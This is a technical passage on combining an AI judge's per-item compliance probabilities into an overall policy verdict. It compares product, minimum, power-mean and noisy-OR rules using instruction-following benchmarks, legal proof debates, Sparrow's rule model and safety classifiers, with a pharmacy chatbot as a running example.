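*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tests whether multiplying the item probabilities can predict how often a language model follows all of its instructions. Its benchmark, ManyIFEval, combines 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleep, with 15 types of instruction, such as using exactly two bullet points or avoiding certain words. Each task appears in ten versions, with one to ten compatible instructions, and programs check whether the response follows each one. Because the tasks stay the same, a drop in performance must come from the added instructions. A second benchmark, StyleMBPP, adds one to six style rules to 500 Python programming problems.

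The researchers compared five predictions of the share of responses that follow everything:

- A product of each instruction's success rate when it is the only instruction in the prompt.
- A product of each instruction's success rate when it appears with as many others as in the prompts whose result they want to predict.
- A beta-binomial model, in which the success probability itself varies, so that successes and failures can cluster.
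- A logistic regression on the number of instructions, which fits a straight line to the *log-odds* of complete success, log(p / (1 − p)).
- A logistic regression that also uses the types of instruction.

They estimated the models on about half of the prompts and tested them on the other half, which used different tasks. The table gives the average absolute error over six language models:

| Prediction | Writing, 5 instructions | Writing, 10 instructions | Code, 6 style rules |
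|---|---|---|---|
| Product of rates measured alone | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Product of rates measured together | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Logistic, number only | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Logistic, number and types | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Multiplying compliance rates measured one instruction at a time gives too high an estimate, because instructions are harder to follow when given together. GPT-4o followed 94% of instructions given alone and 85% of those given ten at a time. The first rate predicts that it would follow all ten in 0.94^10 ≈ 54% of responses, and the second predicts 0.85^10 ≈ 20%. The observed share was 21%. On the code benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines within 79 characters in 97% of programs when that was the only rule, but in 2% when there were five others.

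Policy checking has no direct counterpart to this mistake, because the judge always sees the finished response. But a team could make it when forecasting how well a chatbot will follow a longer policy, if it tested the chatbot on one rule at a time. A team that forecasts with logistic regression still needs to test long policies. When Harada and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on prompts with at most five instructions, its prediction for ten was off by 0.15. When they used prompts with up to nine, the error was 0.03.

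Multiplication has been less accurate elsewhere. Xu and colleagues compared the share of tasks on which a model met all k constraints with q^k, where q is the share of single constraints it met. On constraints that programs could check, all 14 models beat this prediction, by an average of 3.0 percentage points with two constraints and 6.0 with three. The average model met all three constraints on 12.5% of tasks, close to double the predicted share. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to hard tasks, in which every constraint is difficult, so failures occur together in the same responses.

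Their results show a similar gap for less mechanical requirements, which were mostly judged by language models. On tasks with seven to nine items, models satisfied about 92.5% of individual items. Multiplying that rate over an average of 7.9 items predicts that 54% of responses would satisfy every item, but 64.5% did. Each judge graded all of a task's items in one call, so errors repeated across items may explain part of the difference.

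The gap can be much larger when the average covers very different models. When prompts contained eight constraints, Vasileva's models satisfied about 41% of them on average. Multiplying gives 0.41^8, or less than 0.1% of responses satisfying all eight, but 5.7% did. This can happen even if failures are independent within each model. If half of the models satisfied 80% of constraints and the other half 2%, the average would also be 41%, and about 8% of responses would satisfy all eight.

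Harada and colleagues' result therefore supports multiplying rates for one model under matching conditions, at least for simple, compatible instructions. It provides little evidence about whether a product gives the right probability for one response. Logistic regression predicted the writing results equally well using only the number of instructions, without information about the response or which instructions it had to follow. For GPT-4o with ten instructions, the regression predicts a probability of about 0.2 whether the response follows all ten or breaks six.

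A verdict also combines a different kind of number. Harada and colleagues multiplied frequencies that programs had counted over many responses, with no doubt about any single response. A judge's item probabilities express its doubts about one response. Those doubts can be independent even if failures cluster across responses, as with the careful and careless pharmacy replies. To test the product rule for verdicts, a researcher would have to multiply the judge's probabilities for each response and check whether, say, 60% of the responses with a product near 0.60 complied. Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge ManyIFEval responses, but they compared only its overall pass rate with that of the programs, and found GPT-4o much too lenient.

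### Multiplying answers to rank documents

Multiplying a judge's probabilities for each text has worked well in search. *Every Clause Counts* (Ahmed and Al Musaddiq, 2026) describes a system that reorders search results when a query includes conditions, such as "for beginners" or "official sources only". One language model splits the query into a topic and a list of clauses. A smaller judge model, Clef-flash, then gives the probability that a document is useful for the topic and the probability that it meets each clause. The document's score is the product of these probabilities, with no weights or training.

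The system removes all conditions from the topic so that none is counted twice. If the question about the topic still contained "for beginners", the judge might lower its answer for an expert text, and the separate clause for that condition would then lower the score again. A second call to the parsing model deletes clauses that the user did not ask for or that repeat an earlier one. An invented clause is worse than a missing one here because it can push the only relevant document out of the top ten, while a missing clause leaves an ordinary relevance ranking.

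The researchers tested the system on InfoSearch, a benchmark that runs each query with no condition, with a condition and with its opposite. Its main measure, WISE, is high when documents that meet the condition move up the ranking when the condition is added and down when its opposite is added. The system scored 50.9, compared with a published 33.5 for GPT-4o, which ordered whole lists of documents. When they left out the clauses and ranked by relevance alone, WISE fell to −4.0.

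The comparison with GPT-4o mixes the effect of splitting the query with that of using another model. Ahmed and Al Musaddiq therefore also asked Clef-flash a single question about each document, whether it is useful for the query, including its instruction. On 300 queries, the single question had a WISE of 32.9 and the product had 47.6 (95% confidence interval for the difference, 7.3 to 22.2 points). Most of the gain came from conditions on audience and format, and the single question did better on conditions about the source. Some of the gain may also come from asking about relevance on a four-level scale instead of yes or no. The product ranked documents slightly better even for queries without conditions.

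This is good evidence for asking narrow questions, but ranking is an easier test for the product than policy checking. All the documents for a query are scored on the same clauses, so a long list of clauses lowers every score but doesn't necessarily change the order. Even squaring every product would leave the ranking and its WISE score unchanged. In policy checking, squaring the pharmacy reply's 0.657 would lower it to 0.43 and turn a pass into a fail at a threshold of 0.5.

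On SICR, InfoSearch's stricter measure, the system scored lower than GPT-4o (19.2 against 32.1) and, on the 300 queries, lower than the single question (20.3 against 37.0). SICR counts a query as a success only if the matching document's own score rises when the user adds a condition and falls when the user adds the opposite condition. A product of probabilities can hardly rise when a clause is added, because each new clause multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1. If a document has a relevance of 0.70 and meets a new clause with probability 0.95, its score drops to 0.665. The document can still rise in the ranking, because documents that fail the clause drop much further. For conditions on language, 159 of 200 queries had a SICR of zero, mostly because the matching document's score fell slightly.

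When the researchers calculated SICR from ranks instead of raw scores, the system's figure rose from 19.2 to 67.0, higher than the single question's 52.0 on the 300 queries.

The researchers also tried replacing the product with a mean, which lets a satisfied clause raise the score. The example document's score would rise from 0.70 to 0.825. SICR rose to 33.0, but WISE fell from 50.9 to 47.4. They chose this variant after seeing the test results, so they present it only as evidence about how SICR works. The drawback of the mean is that it penalizes a failed clause less than the product does. A document with a relevance of 0.70 and a clause probability of 0.10 has a mean of 0.40 but a product of 0.07.

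The fall that SICR penalizes is correct for a compliance probability, because a response can never be more likely to meet six requirements than to meet the first five.

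## Taking the lowest item, and the means that come close to it

*Minimum scoring* takes the lowest item probability as the overall figure:

overall figure = min(p_1, p_2, …, p_n)

The pharmacy reply scores 0.80, the probability of item 5, compared with 0.657 under the product rule. The other four items would change the score only if one of them fell below 0.80. Comparing the minimum with a threshold gives the same verdict as comparing every item with it, because the lowest item passes only if all the others do.

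### A probability or a degree of satisfaction

The minimum is the highest overall compliance probability that the Boole-Fréchet bounds allow. It is correct only if every response that violates another item also violates the item with the lowest compliance probability. Violations of the other items need not overlap with each other.

Item 3 and the general dosing item from the previous section meet this condition, so the minimum of their probabilities, 0.93, is exactly right. The pharmacy's five original items are unlikely to meet it, because whether the chatbot poses as a human pharmacist has no obvious connection with what "ask someone" means.

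The numbers could also be degrees of satisfaction. Fuzzy logic allows statements to be partly true, and its standard "and" takes the minimum, so "A and B" is as true as the less true of the two. *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) quotes an illustration from the legal scholar Kevin Clermont. One could say that a slightly sloppy drawing of a circle has a 90% probability of being a perfect circle, or that it belongs to the set of circles to degree 0.90. The degree is the better description, because anyone looking at the drawing can see that it isn't perfect.

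If 0.80 on item 5 is a probability, the judge is unsure whether "ask someone" counts as sending the customer to a pharmacist. Once the pharmacy decides whether it does, the probability becomes 0 or 1. If 0.80 is a degree of compliance, the reply mostly satisfies the item, and no further information would change that.

A team makes a mistake when it combines probabilities with the fuzzy "and", which takes the minimum, and then treats the result as a probability. Suppose a calibrated judge gives 100 replies 0.60 on each of two items, and its doubts about the two are independent. About 36 of the replies satisfy both items. The minimum is 0.60, which overstates that share even if the team calls it a degree of truth. If the scores were actually degrees of truth, every reply would satisfy both items to degree 0.60, and the pharmacy would have to decide whether that was good enough.

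The judge's answers to yes/no items are probabilities, so fuzzy logic does not justify taking their minimum. Some requirements, such as a friendly tone, do come in degrees. The pharmacy can still use probabilities for these if it sets a threshold, such as how friendly a reply must be, and asks the judge how likely the reply is to meet it.

### Long lists, repeated items and several doubts

Taking the minimum does not lower a reply's score just because the policy has many items. A reply that gets 0.95 on each of twenty items scores 0.95, whereas multiplying the probabilities gives 0.36. Taking the minimum helps most when the judge's uncertainty has nothing to do with the reply. Items that don't apply don't lower the score, as long as the judge gives them a higher probability than the lowest-scoring item that applies.

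Repeated items also don't change the minimum. The pharmacy's sixth item, which repeats the doubt in item 5, lowers the product but leaves the minimum at 0.80. A team might prefer the minimum for this reason alone if a language model wrote its checklist and nobody has removed the overlaps.

The minimum also shows which item to fix. If the pharmacy rewrites the last sentence of the reply and item 5 rises to 0.99, the score rises to 0.90 and item 4 is the next one to look at. This advantage is small, because anyone with the list of item probabilities can find the lowest one under any aggregation rule.

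But the minimum ignores how many items are in doubt. A reply with one item at 0.80 and nine at 1.00 gets the same score, 0.80, as a reply with all ten at 0.80. The first reply has an 80% chance of complying, while the second has a chance of about 11% if the doubts are independent. The score also stays the same if item 3 in the pharmacy example drops from 0.95 to 0.81, even though the estimated risk of an unsafe dose rises from 5% to 19%.

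These errors all make replies look safer than they are, because the true probability can't be higher than the minimum. A fail is therefore reliable if the item probabilities are right. When the lowest item is below the threshold, the overall compliance probability is too, however the violations overlap. A pass is much weaker evidence. For example, the "take two of those" reply gets a minimum of 0.50 even though it breaks one of two items whichever way one reads it.

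### Two elements at 0.6 in court

Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether to check requirements one by one or multiply their probabilities. In most civil cases in the United States, the plaintiff must prove a claim by a "preponderance of the evidence", which scholars usually interpret as a probability above 0.5. A claim consists of *elements*, such as the defendant's negligence and its having caused the harm. Suppose the plaintiff proves each of these two elements to a probability of 0.6. Both pass, but if they are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With a third independent element at 0.6, it would be 0.216.

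This conflict, known as the *conjunction problem*, became a major dispute after Cohen (1977) used it in *The Probable and the Provable* to argue that legal proof does not follow the ordinary rules of probability. The encyclopedia entry *Legal Probabilism* summarizes his argument. Common-law courts seem to accept that a plaintiff who has proved two claims to the required standard has also proved them together. But two claims can each meet a probability threshold when their conjunction does not, so the standard of proof cannot be a threshold on an ordinary probability. Cohen concluded that multiplying probabilities should not be a core part of legal proof.

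Cohen used a companion argument to show what he thought was wrong with ordinary probability. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid, and it issued no tickets. The probability that any given spectator did not pay is 0.501, so the organisers could apparently sue that spectator and win. They could then sue the other 999 in the same way and collect 1,000 admission fees, although 499 people had already paid. Cohen blamed the assumption that the two sides divide a fixed amount of merit, so that whatever one side lacks belongs to the other. He wanted courts to compare the strength of the two cases instead, so that a low figure for the plaintiff's claim would not automatically mean a strong case for the defendant.

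Cohen's alternative grades a hypothesis by how many kinds of challenge it survives. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, explains that the tests come in a fixed order and each one includes all the earlier ones. Suppose one hypothesis survives the first four tests and another the first six. The claim that both are true survives only four, so its grade is the lower of the two.

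This makes the minimum a natural rule for Cohen's grades, but those grades only rank hypotheses by support. Graydon stresses that they don't show how much more support one hypothesis has than another, and that arithmetic on them is meaningless. A hypothesis that survives four of eight tests does not therefore have a probability of 0.5. Cohen also held that intermediate grades from different fields mostly can't be compared. A judge's item probabilities are not such grades, so Cohen's case for the minimum doesn't carry over to them.

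Clermont, in *Death of paradox*, later used fuzzy logic to defend taking the minimum. If fault is true to degree 0.60 and causation is true to degree 0.60, then both together are true to degree 0.60, and the plaintiff wins. The result doesn't depend on how many elements the law divides a claim into, or on whether they are independent. Clermont concedes that the problem may be small in practice, since a case may have only one disputed element and jurors tend to build a story about the whole case.

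Schwartz and Sober reply that there is no paradox, because the conflict arises only if proving each element is *sufficient* to win. If it is only *necessary*, the plaintiff has to prove every element and the claim as a whole, and a plaintiff with two independent elements at 0.6 loses. They find that this reading is consistent with probability theory and with most American jury instructions, although verdict forms with a separate question for each element are less clear.

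The drawback of multiplying is that it sets a demanding standard. With four independent elements, the plaintiff would have to prove each one to a probability of about 0.84 to get the whole claim above 0.5. Schwartz and Sober do not consider this unfair, and they argue that the elements of a real claim are usually linked, so one should multiply conditional probabilities. If causation has a probability of 0.60 overall but 0.85 once the jury assumes negligence, the claim in the example reaches 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51, which is above the threshold.

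They also find that one of Clermont's examples seems to support the minimum only because it combines a probability with a degree. There is a 60% probability that Tom was the perpetrator, and the perpetrator was 70% at fault. Clermont takes the minimum and puts Tom's fault at 60%. But this treats 70% fault as enough to settle that element, which amounts to giving it a probability of 1, so the product is also 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the 70% were the probability that the perpetrator was at fault, and independent of who did it, the answer would be 0.42.

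Another argument for letting the plaintiff win, which *Legal Probabilism* attributes to Cheng (2012), compares the claim with each alternative separately. In the two-element case, the alternatives are negligence without causation (0.24), causation without negligence (0.24) and neither (0.16), and the plaintiff's claim, at 0.36, is more probable than any of them. The entry also reports an objection by Urbaniak (2019) that the alternatives together may be more probable than the claim, as they are here, at 0.64. This objection is decisive in policy checking, because a reply is non-compliant whichever item it violates. With twenty independent items, each with a 0.6 probability of compliance, full compliance would still be the most probable single pattern, even though its probability would be only about 0.00004.

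Schwartz and Sober's answer fits a written policy well. The pharmacy requires a reply to satisfy every applicable item, so a high probability on each one is necessary but not sufficient. Unlike a court, which has to work with instructions someone else wrote, a policy team can choose its own decision rule. If the product of the probabilities makes the standard too strict, the team can openly lower the threshold instead of using a figure that overstates compliance.

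### The power mean and the geometric mean

The minimum belongs to a family of averages called *power means*. For an exponent r other than zero, the power mean is

M_r = ((p_1^r + p_2^r + … + p_n^r) / n)^(1/r)

Lower exponents give more influence to low values. As r falls towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the minimum, and as r rises towards infinity, it approaches the maximum. At r = 1 it is the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average. As r approaches 0, it becomes the *geometric mean*, the n-th root of the product:

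(p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n)

For the pharmacy reply, this is the fifth root of 0.657, or 0.919. The table compares several members of the family on that reply and on an invented one that almost certainly violates one of its twenty items:

| Rule | Exponent | Pharmacy reply | Nineteen items at 1.00, one at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| Power mean | −8 | 0.895 | 0.145 |
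| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.917 | 0.690 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.919 | 0.891 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.922 | 0.955 |
| Maximum | +∞ | 0.990 | 1.000 |

The geometric mean removes the effect of length that makes products hard to compare. Five items at 0.95 give 0.95, and so do twenty. The geometric mean is the single probability that, given to every item, would produce the same product, so it describes a typical item. If the n items are independent, the probability of full compliance is the geometric mean raised to the power n. For the pharmacy reply, that is 0.919^5, or about 0.657.

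The probability that a response complies with every item can't exceed its lowest item probability, and no power mean is lower than that minimum. So 0.919 is too high for the pharmacy reply, however the violations overlap. The invented reply has at most a 10% chance of complying, but its geometric mean is 0.891.

A fixed threshold on the geometric mean also becomes more lenient as the policy grows. With a threshold of 0.90, the product of the item probabilities must be at least 0.59 for a five-item policy, but only 0.12 for a twenty-item policy. Removing the effect of length means the score no longer reflects the real increase in risk that comes with having more rules to break.

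### How Sparrow ranked its replies

Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot from DeepMind, used the geometric mean to choose between replies. Its developers wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). People then tried to make the chatbot break one specified rule at a time and recorded whether it had. The developers used these records to train a model to estimate the probability that a dialogue violated a given rule. They trained a separate model to predict which replies people preferred.

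For each turn, Sparrow generated eight candidate replies, four of them based on web search results, and showed the user the one with the highest score:

score = e^R / (e^R + e^A) × (r_1 × r_2 × … × r_n)^(1/n)

Here R is the reply's preference score, A is the average preference score on validation data, and r_i is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. The preference term is 0.50 when R equals A and rises towards 1 as R increases. Glaese and colleagues describe the formula as loosely inspired by "product of experts", which combines models by multiplying their outputs.

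The n-th root makes the rules count for less when the formula multiplies the rule term by the preference term. It would not affect a ranking on rules alone, because all eight candidates face the same rules. Suppose the formula covers all 23 rules, and one candidate has a probability of 0.05 of following one rule and 1.00 of following each of the others. Its rule term is 0.05^(1/23) ≈ 0.88. If its preference score is one point above average, its preference term is 0.73 and its total is 0.64. A candidate that certainly follows every rule but has an average preference score totals only 0.50 and ranks lower. Without the root, the first candidate's total would be 0.04.

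In training, Glaese and colleagues instead used the arithmetic mean of the rule scores. They rescaled it and added it to the preference score as part of the chatbot's reward, so a more appealing reply could again make up for a likely violation. When people tried to make the finished system break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. That figure reflects both the training and the ranking, so it isn't evidence for the geometric mean in particular.

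### A power mean with an adjustable exponent

*Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (Meshkov, 2026) lets the user choose the exponent according to how strict an evaluation should be. A language model splits a response into short statements and assigns each statement one of five verdicts, from fully supported to not supported at all, with weights of 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.0. These weights are degrees of satisfaction, so the method doesn't confuse degrees with probabilities, but its score is not a probability of compliance.

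The user sets a "temperature" T between 0.1 and 1.0, which is unrelated to a language model's sampling temperature. The exponent of the power mean rises linearly from −8 at T = 0.1 to 12.25 at T = 1.0, and T = 0.5 gives the arithmetic mean. The method multiplies the power mean by a penalty, (1 − f)^(1.5 − T), where f is the share of statements with the lowest verdict. Changing T requires no further calls to the judge.

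Meshkov motivates the method with a medical reply that gets three symptoms of a heart attack right but gives the wrong referral when the patient needs immediate hospital care. The arithmetic mean of its four verdicts is 0.75, while Meshkov suggests that an expert would give 0.3 to 0.5. The strict settings give scores below this range. Zero cannot be raised to a negative power, so the method replaces a weight of zero with one billionth whenever the exponent is negative. One unsupported statement then brings the score down to practically zero. For a response with nine fully supported statements and one unsupported one, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the score from 0.81 to almost zero.

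Meshkov tested the method on three sets of about 170 to 200 texts that people had rated: news summaries for faithfulness to the article, news summaries for relevance, and chatbot replies for how well they kept to the context. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge throughout. Meshkov compared the method with two existing evaluation tools, RAGAS, which averages yes/no verdicts, and DeepEval, which uses three levels. He scored each by its Spearman rank correlation with the human ratings, which is 1 when both sets of scores put the texts in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

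| Method | Faithfulness | Relevance | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power mean, T = 0.2 | 0.642 | 0.476 | 0.153 |
| Power mean, T = 0.5 | 0.663 | 0.480 | 0.168 |
| Power mean, T = 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.455 | 0.173 |
| RAGAS | 0.676 | 0.411 | 0.171 |
| DeepEval | 0.395 | 0.315 | −0.052 |

The method's only significant advantage over RAGAS was on relevance (p = 0.041). Meshkov picked the best temperature for each dataset using the same texts used for evaluation, which slightly inflates the method's results. For relevance, that temperature was 0.5, where the power mean is the arithmetic mean.

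Meshkov also removed parts of the method one at a time, reusing the same verdicts. Fixing the exponent at 1 lowered the correlation by 0.004 on faithfulness and 0.008 on dialogue, and did not change it on relevance. Reducing the five verdict levels to two lowered the correlation on relevance from 0.480 to 0.236. Removing the penalty for unsupported statements lowered the correlation on faithfulness by 0.057. On these data, most of the method's improvement comes from the more detailed verdicts and the penalty, and the choice of mean hardly matters.

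Rank correlations are also weak evidence of whether a fixed threshold would work. On faithfulness, the power mean and RAGAS ranked the summaries about equally well, but the power mean's scores differed from the human ratings by 0.356 on average, compared with 0.259 for RAGAS.

Meshkov recommends low temperatures for medicine, finance and security, where one bad statement can do serious harm. The experiments don't test this advice, because the raters graded news summaries and conversation on general qualities. A rater may give a summary four out of five despite one unsupported claim, and on faithfulness and dialogue the strictest settings agreed with the raters least. Testing the advice would require texts that experts had marked as acceptable or unacceptable under a rule that doesn't allow even one such error.

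## Noisy-OR and the probability of any violation

A team can calculate how likely a reply is to violate at least one item, instead of how likely it is to satisfy them all. *Noisy-OR* is a standard formula for cases where any one of several causes can produce the same effect. Zhang and Poole, in *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference*, give the example of a burglar alarm connected to several motion sensors. "Or" means that the alarm rings if any sensor activates, and "noisy" means that each sensor may miss the burglar. If two sensors miss 10% and 20% of burglars, and they fail independently, the alarm stays silent for 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of them.

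The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1961. In the 1980s Judea Pearl and others used it in *belief networks*, which are diagrams of how uncertain events influence one another. Much of this early work carries a 2013 date because it went online only then. *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (Heckerman, 2013) applied noisy-OR to a medical system with over 600 diseases. For a symptom that ten diseases can cause, noisy-OR needs only ten numbers from an expert, who would otherwise have to estimate how likely the symptom is under each of the 1,024 combinations of those diseases.

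For a written policy, the causes are violated items and the effect is a violation of the policy. Let v_i = 1 − p_i be the violation probability of item i. If violating any item always violates the policy, noisy-OR gives

P(violation) = 1 − (1 − v_1)(1 − v_2) … (1 − v_n)

Each factor 1 − v_i equals p_i, so the noisy-OR probability of any violation is 1 minus the product of the item compliance probabilities. For the pharmacy reply, this is 1 − 0.657 = 0.343. Rejecting replies with a violation probability above 0.30 gives the same verdicts as rejecting those with a product below 0.70. In this form, noisy-OR is equivalent to the product rule and depends on the same independence assumption.

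The formula must take violation probabilities. If a developer enters the items' compliance probabilities by mistake, the result is the probability that the reply satisfies at least one item, which is 0.9999997 for the pharmacy reply.

Belief networks also use noisy-OR in reverse, to work out which cause is responsible. Suppose a complaint establishes that the pharmacy reply broke the policy, but not how. The probability that it violates item 5 rises from 0.20 to 0.20 / 0.343 = 0.58, and the probability for item 4 from 0.10 to 0.29. If a pharmacist then confirms that the reply violates item 5, the probability for item 4 falls back to 0.10, because the item 5 violation already explains the complaint. Dedieu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation*, call this effect "explaining away".

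### Link strengths and the leak

The full model has two further kinds of parameter. The *link strength* c_i is the probability that violating item i, with no other violation, really counts as a violation of the policy. The *leak* is the probability that a reply violates the policy even though it satisfies every item. With both included, the formula is

P(violation) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − c_1 v_1)(1 − c_2 v_2) … (1 − c_n v_n)

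Item i causes no policy violation if the reply satisfies it, which has probability 1 − v_i, or if the reply violates it without breaking the policy as a result, which has probability v_i(1 − c_i). These probabilities add up to 1 − c_i v_i. The reply follows the policy only if neither the items nor the leak cause a policy violation.

Suppose the pharmacy's policy lets the chatbot skip the referral when the customer has already discussed the medicine with a doctor, but item 5 doesn't mention this exception. Reviewers find that half of the replies that violate item 5 are acceptable under the policy, so c_5 is 0.5. If the other links are 1, the factor for item 5 rises from 0.80 to 1 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.90, and the violation probability falls from 0.343 to 0.261. The policy also forbids rude replies, which no item covers. If 2% of replies that satisfy all five items still break the policy, the leak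 is 0.02 and the violation probability rises to 0.276.

That figure now estimates the probability that a reviewer who applied the whole policy would reject the reply, rather than the probability that the reply violates an item. The probability of rejection is closer to what the pharmacy wants to know.

However, a link strength is an average over many replies. The customer with high blood pressure hasn't mentioned speaking to a doctor, so the exception probably doesn't cover her, and halving the risk for her reply is a mistake. A better approach would be to write the exception into item 5 and let the judge check whether it applies. Link strengths are more useful when the exceptions are too varied to write down.

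Veto items need a link strength of 1. With a link strength of 0.5 and no leak, a reply that certainly violates the item but satisfies all the others gets a violation probability of only 0.5.

The leak is the same for every reply, so it can't help distinguish good replies from bad ones. With a leak of 0.02, even a flawless reply has a violation probability of 0.02, so a team that required a probability below 0.01 would reject every reply. A large leak is a sign that the policy needs more items.

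### When violations do not act independently

Noisy-OR with link strengths requires that the uncertainties about the items be independent and that whether one violation counts not depend on whether another does. Heckerman calls the second condition *causal independence*. Zhang and Poole use lottery tickets to show how it can fail. Tickets in different lotteries affect a buyer's wealth independently, but if two tickets are in the same lottery, one winning makes the other less likely to win.

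Small violations can add up. A reviewer might forgive a slightly vague warning or a slightly vague referral, but reject a reply that has both. If each problem has a link strength of 0.1, noisy-OR assigns a violation probability of 0.19 to a reply with both, even if reviewers always reject such replies.

Noisy-OR can also overestimate the probability of a violation. Suppose a reply certainly violates two items, but both count only if reviewers decide that the reply gives personal medical advice, which has a probability of 0.5. Noisy-OR treats this as two independent chances and gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but the correct probability is 0.5. *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (Provan, 2013) derives the same overestimate for diseases that cause a symptom through a shared intermediate condition. If the network leaves out the condition and links each disease directly to the symptom, it counts the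 uncertain step from condition to symptom once for every disease. The pharmacy could avoid this by making "personal medical advice" a separate question and applying its probability once to the whole group of items.

### Estimating the parameters

To estimate the parameters, a team needs replies for which people have labelled each item and also given an overall verdict under the full policy. The leak is the share of replies that violate no item but still break the policy. The link strength comes from replies that violate only one item. *Masking schemes for universal marginalisers* (2020), on medical diagnosis, gives the relation needed for this. With a single cause present, the effect is absent only if both the leak and that cause fail to produce it, so

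share judged compliant = (1 − leak) × (1 − c_i)

Suppose reviewers reject 10 of 500 replies that violate no item, so the leak is 0.02. Of 100 replies that violate only item 5, they accept 49. Then 1 − c_5 = 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.50, so the link strength c_5 is also 0.50. Without dividing by 0.98, the team would get 0.51 and count the leak twice. The error is small here, but if the leak were 0.20, the same 49 acceptances would give a link strength of 0.39, and the team would still get 0.51 if it skipped the division.

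This method ignores replies that violate several items. To use them as well, a team can fit all the parameters at once. Dedieu and colleagues write noisy-OR in a form that suits this:

P(no violation) = exp(−(θ_0 + sum of θ_i over the violated items))

Here θ_i = −ln(1 − c_i), and θ_0 is the same function of the leak. A link strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, and a leak of 0.02 becomes about 0.02. A program then adjusts the values to make the observed verdicts as probable as possible. None of the values can be negative, so violating another item can never lower the predicted probability that a reply violates the policy.

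Small samples can produce overconfident estimates. If only three replies violate item 3 alone and reviewers reject all three, the estimated link strength is 1, and the model assigns zero probability of being acceptable to every later reply that violates item 3. *Noisy-OR Models with Latent Confounding* (2012) warns of such zero probabilities and recommends adding prior assumptions about the parameters. A simple way to do this is to add one imaginary accepted reply and one imaginary rejected reply, which lowers the estimate to 4/5 = 0.80 if the leak is negligible. If the policy treats an item as a veto, the pharmacy should set that item's link strength to 1 regardless of the sample.

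Experts can also supply the numbers. *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (2013) gives some reason to think rough estimates are good enough, because adding large random errors to the link, leak and prior probabilities of medical networks had only modest effects on diagnosis. But an expert's errors may not be random, and one who consistently overrates the seriousness of violations would push every figure in the same direction. Errors may also matter more for a verdict, which depends on which side of a threshold the probability falls, than for a diagnosis, which can be right even when its probability is wrong.

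If the team has no item labels, it can fit the parameters to the judge's violation probabilities instead. The link strengths then also reflect the judge's errors. If the judge overstates violations of item 4, that item would get a low link strength, even if every real violation of it breaks the policy.

### The largest violation probability

Safety classifiers often take the highest probability over several types of harm. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a family of Google models that classify text for one harm type at a time, such as harassment or hate speech, and get the probability from the yes and no tokens. The researchers took the maximum over harm types to decide whether a text was unsafe overall. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, did the same with four harm types and counted a response as unsafe if the maximum was above 0.5.

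The maximum violation probability is 1 minus the minimum item probability, so using it is equivalent to minimum scoring. For the pharmacy reply, it is 0.20. If the item probabilities are right, both scores can make a reply look safer than it is, but not riskier.

For example, suppose a response has a 0.40 probability of each of four harm types. The maximum is 0.40, so the response passes at a threshold of 0.5. But if the four harms are independent, the probability that the response contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.60^4 = 0.87.

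The right answer depends on what the classifier is unsure about. Suppose it gives an insulting message 0.50 for hate speech and 0.50 for harassment:

- If the only doubt is whether the message is a joke, and it is both kinds of harm if it isn't, the probability of harm is 0.50, as the maximum gives.
- If the two doubts are independent, it is 0.75, as noisy-OR gives.
- If the message is certainly abusive, but it is unclear whether it attacks a group or one person, it is 1.00. Both rules are too low, and the maximum doesn't even exceed the threshold of 0.5.

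A model can assign several harm types to the same example more often than human raters do. ShieldGemma reports that GPT-4 also classified 76% of hate speech examples as harassment, although human raters had given more than one harm label to only 141 of roughly 1,800 harmful test examples. When a model confuses two categories this way, noisy-OR counts much of the same evidence twice.

*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark, gives an example of overlap that fits neither rule, although it combines two judges instead of two items. On one part of the benchmark, one judge flagged 21.4% of responses and the other 23.3%. At least one of them flagged 30.9%, compared with about 40% if their flags were independent and 23.3% if one judge had flagged everything the other did. Much of this overlap must arise because some responses are plainly worse than others, so the figures don't show how doubts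 about a single response are linked.

A more direct test of the maximum comes from Kang and Li (2024), in *R^2-Guard*. They combined the category scores of existing safety classifiers in a network of weighted logical rules. Some rules state that a category implies "unsafe", and others that one category implies another, as instructions for self-harm imply self-harm. If the network has only rules of the first type, its equations reduce to a close relative of noisy-OR:

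odds of safe = starting odds × (1 − c_1 v_1)(1 − c_2 v_2) … (1 − c_n v_n)

The odds that the text is safe are P(safe) / P(unsafe). The starting odds come from a separate estimate of whether the text is unsafe overall. Each c_i equals 1 − e^(−w_i), where w_i is the weight of rule i.

Kang and Li measured how well each method ranked unsafe texts above safe ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The network did better on all six datasets, averaging 0.869 against 0.816 for the maximum category score.

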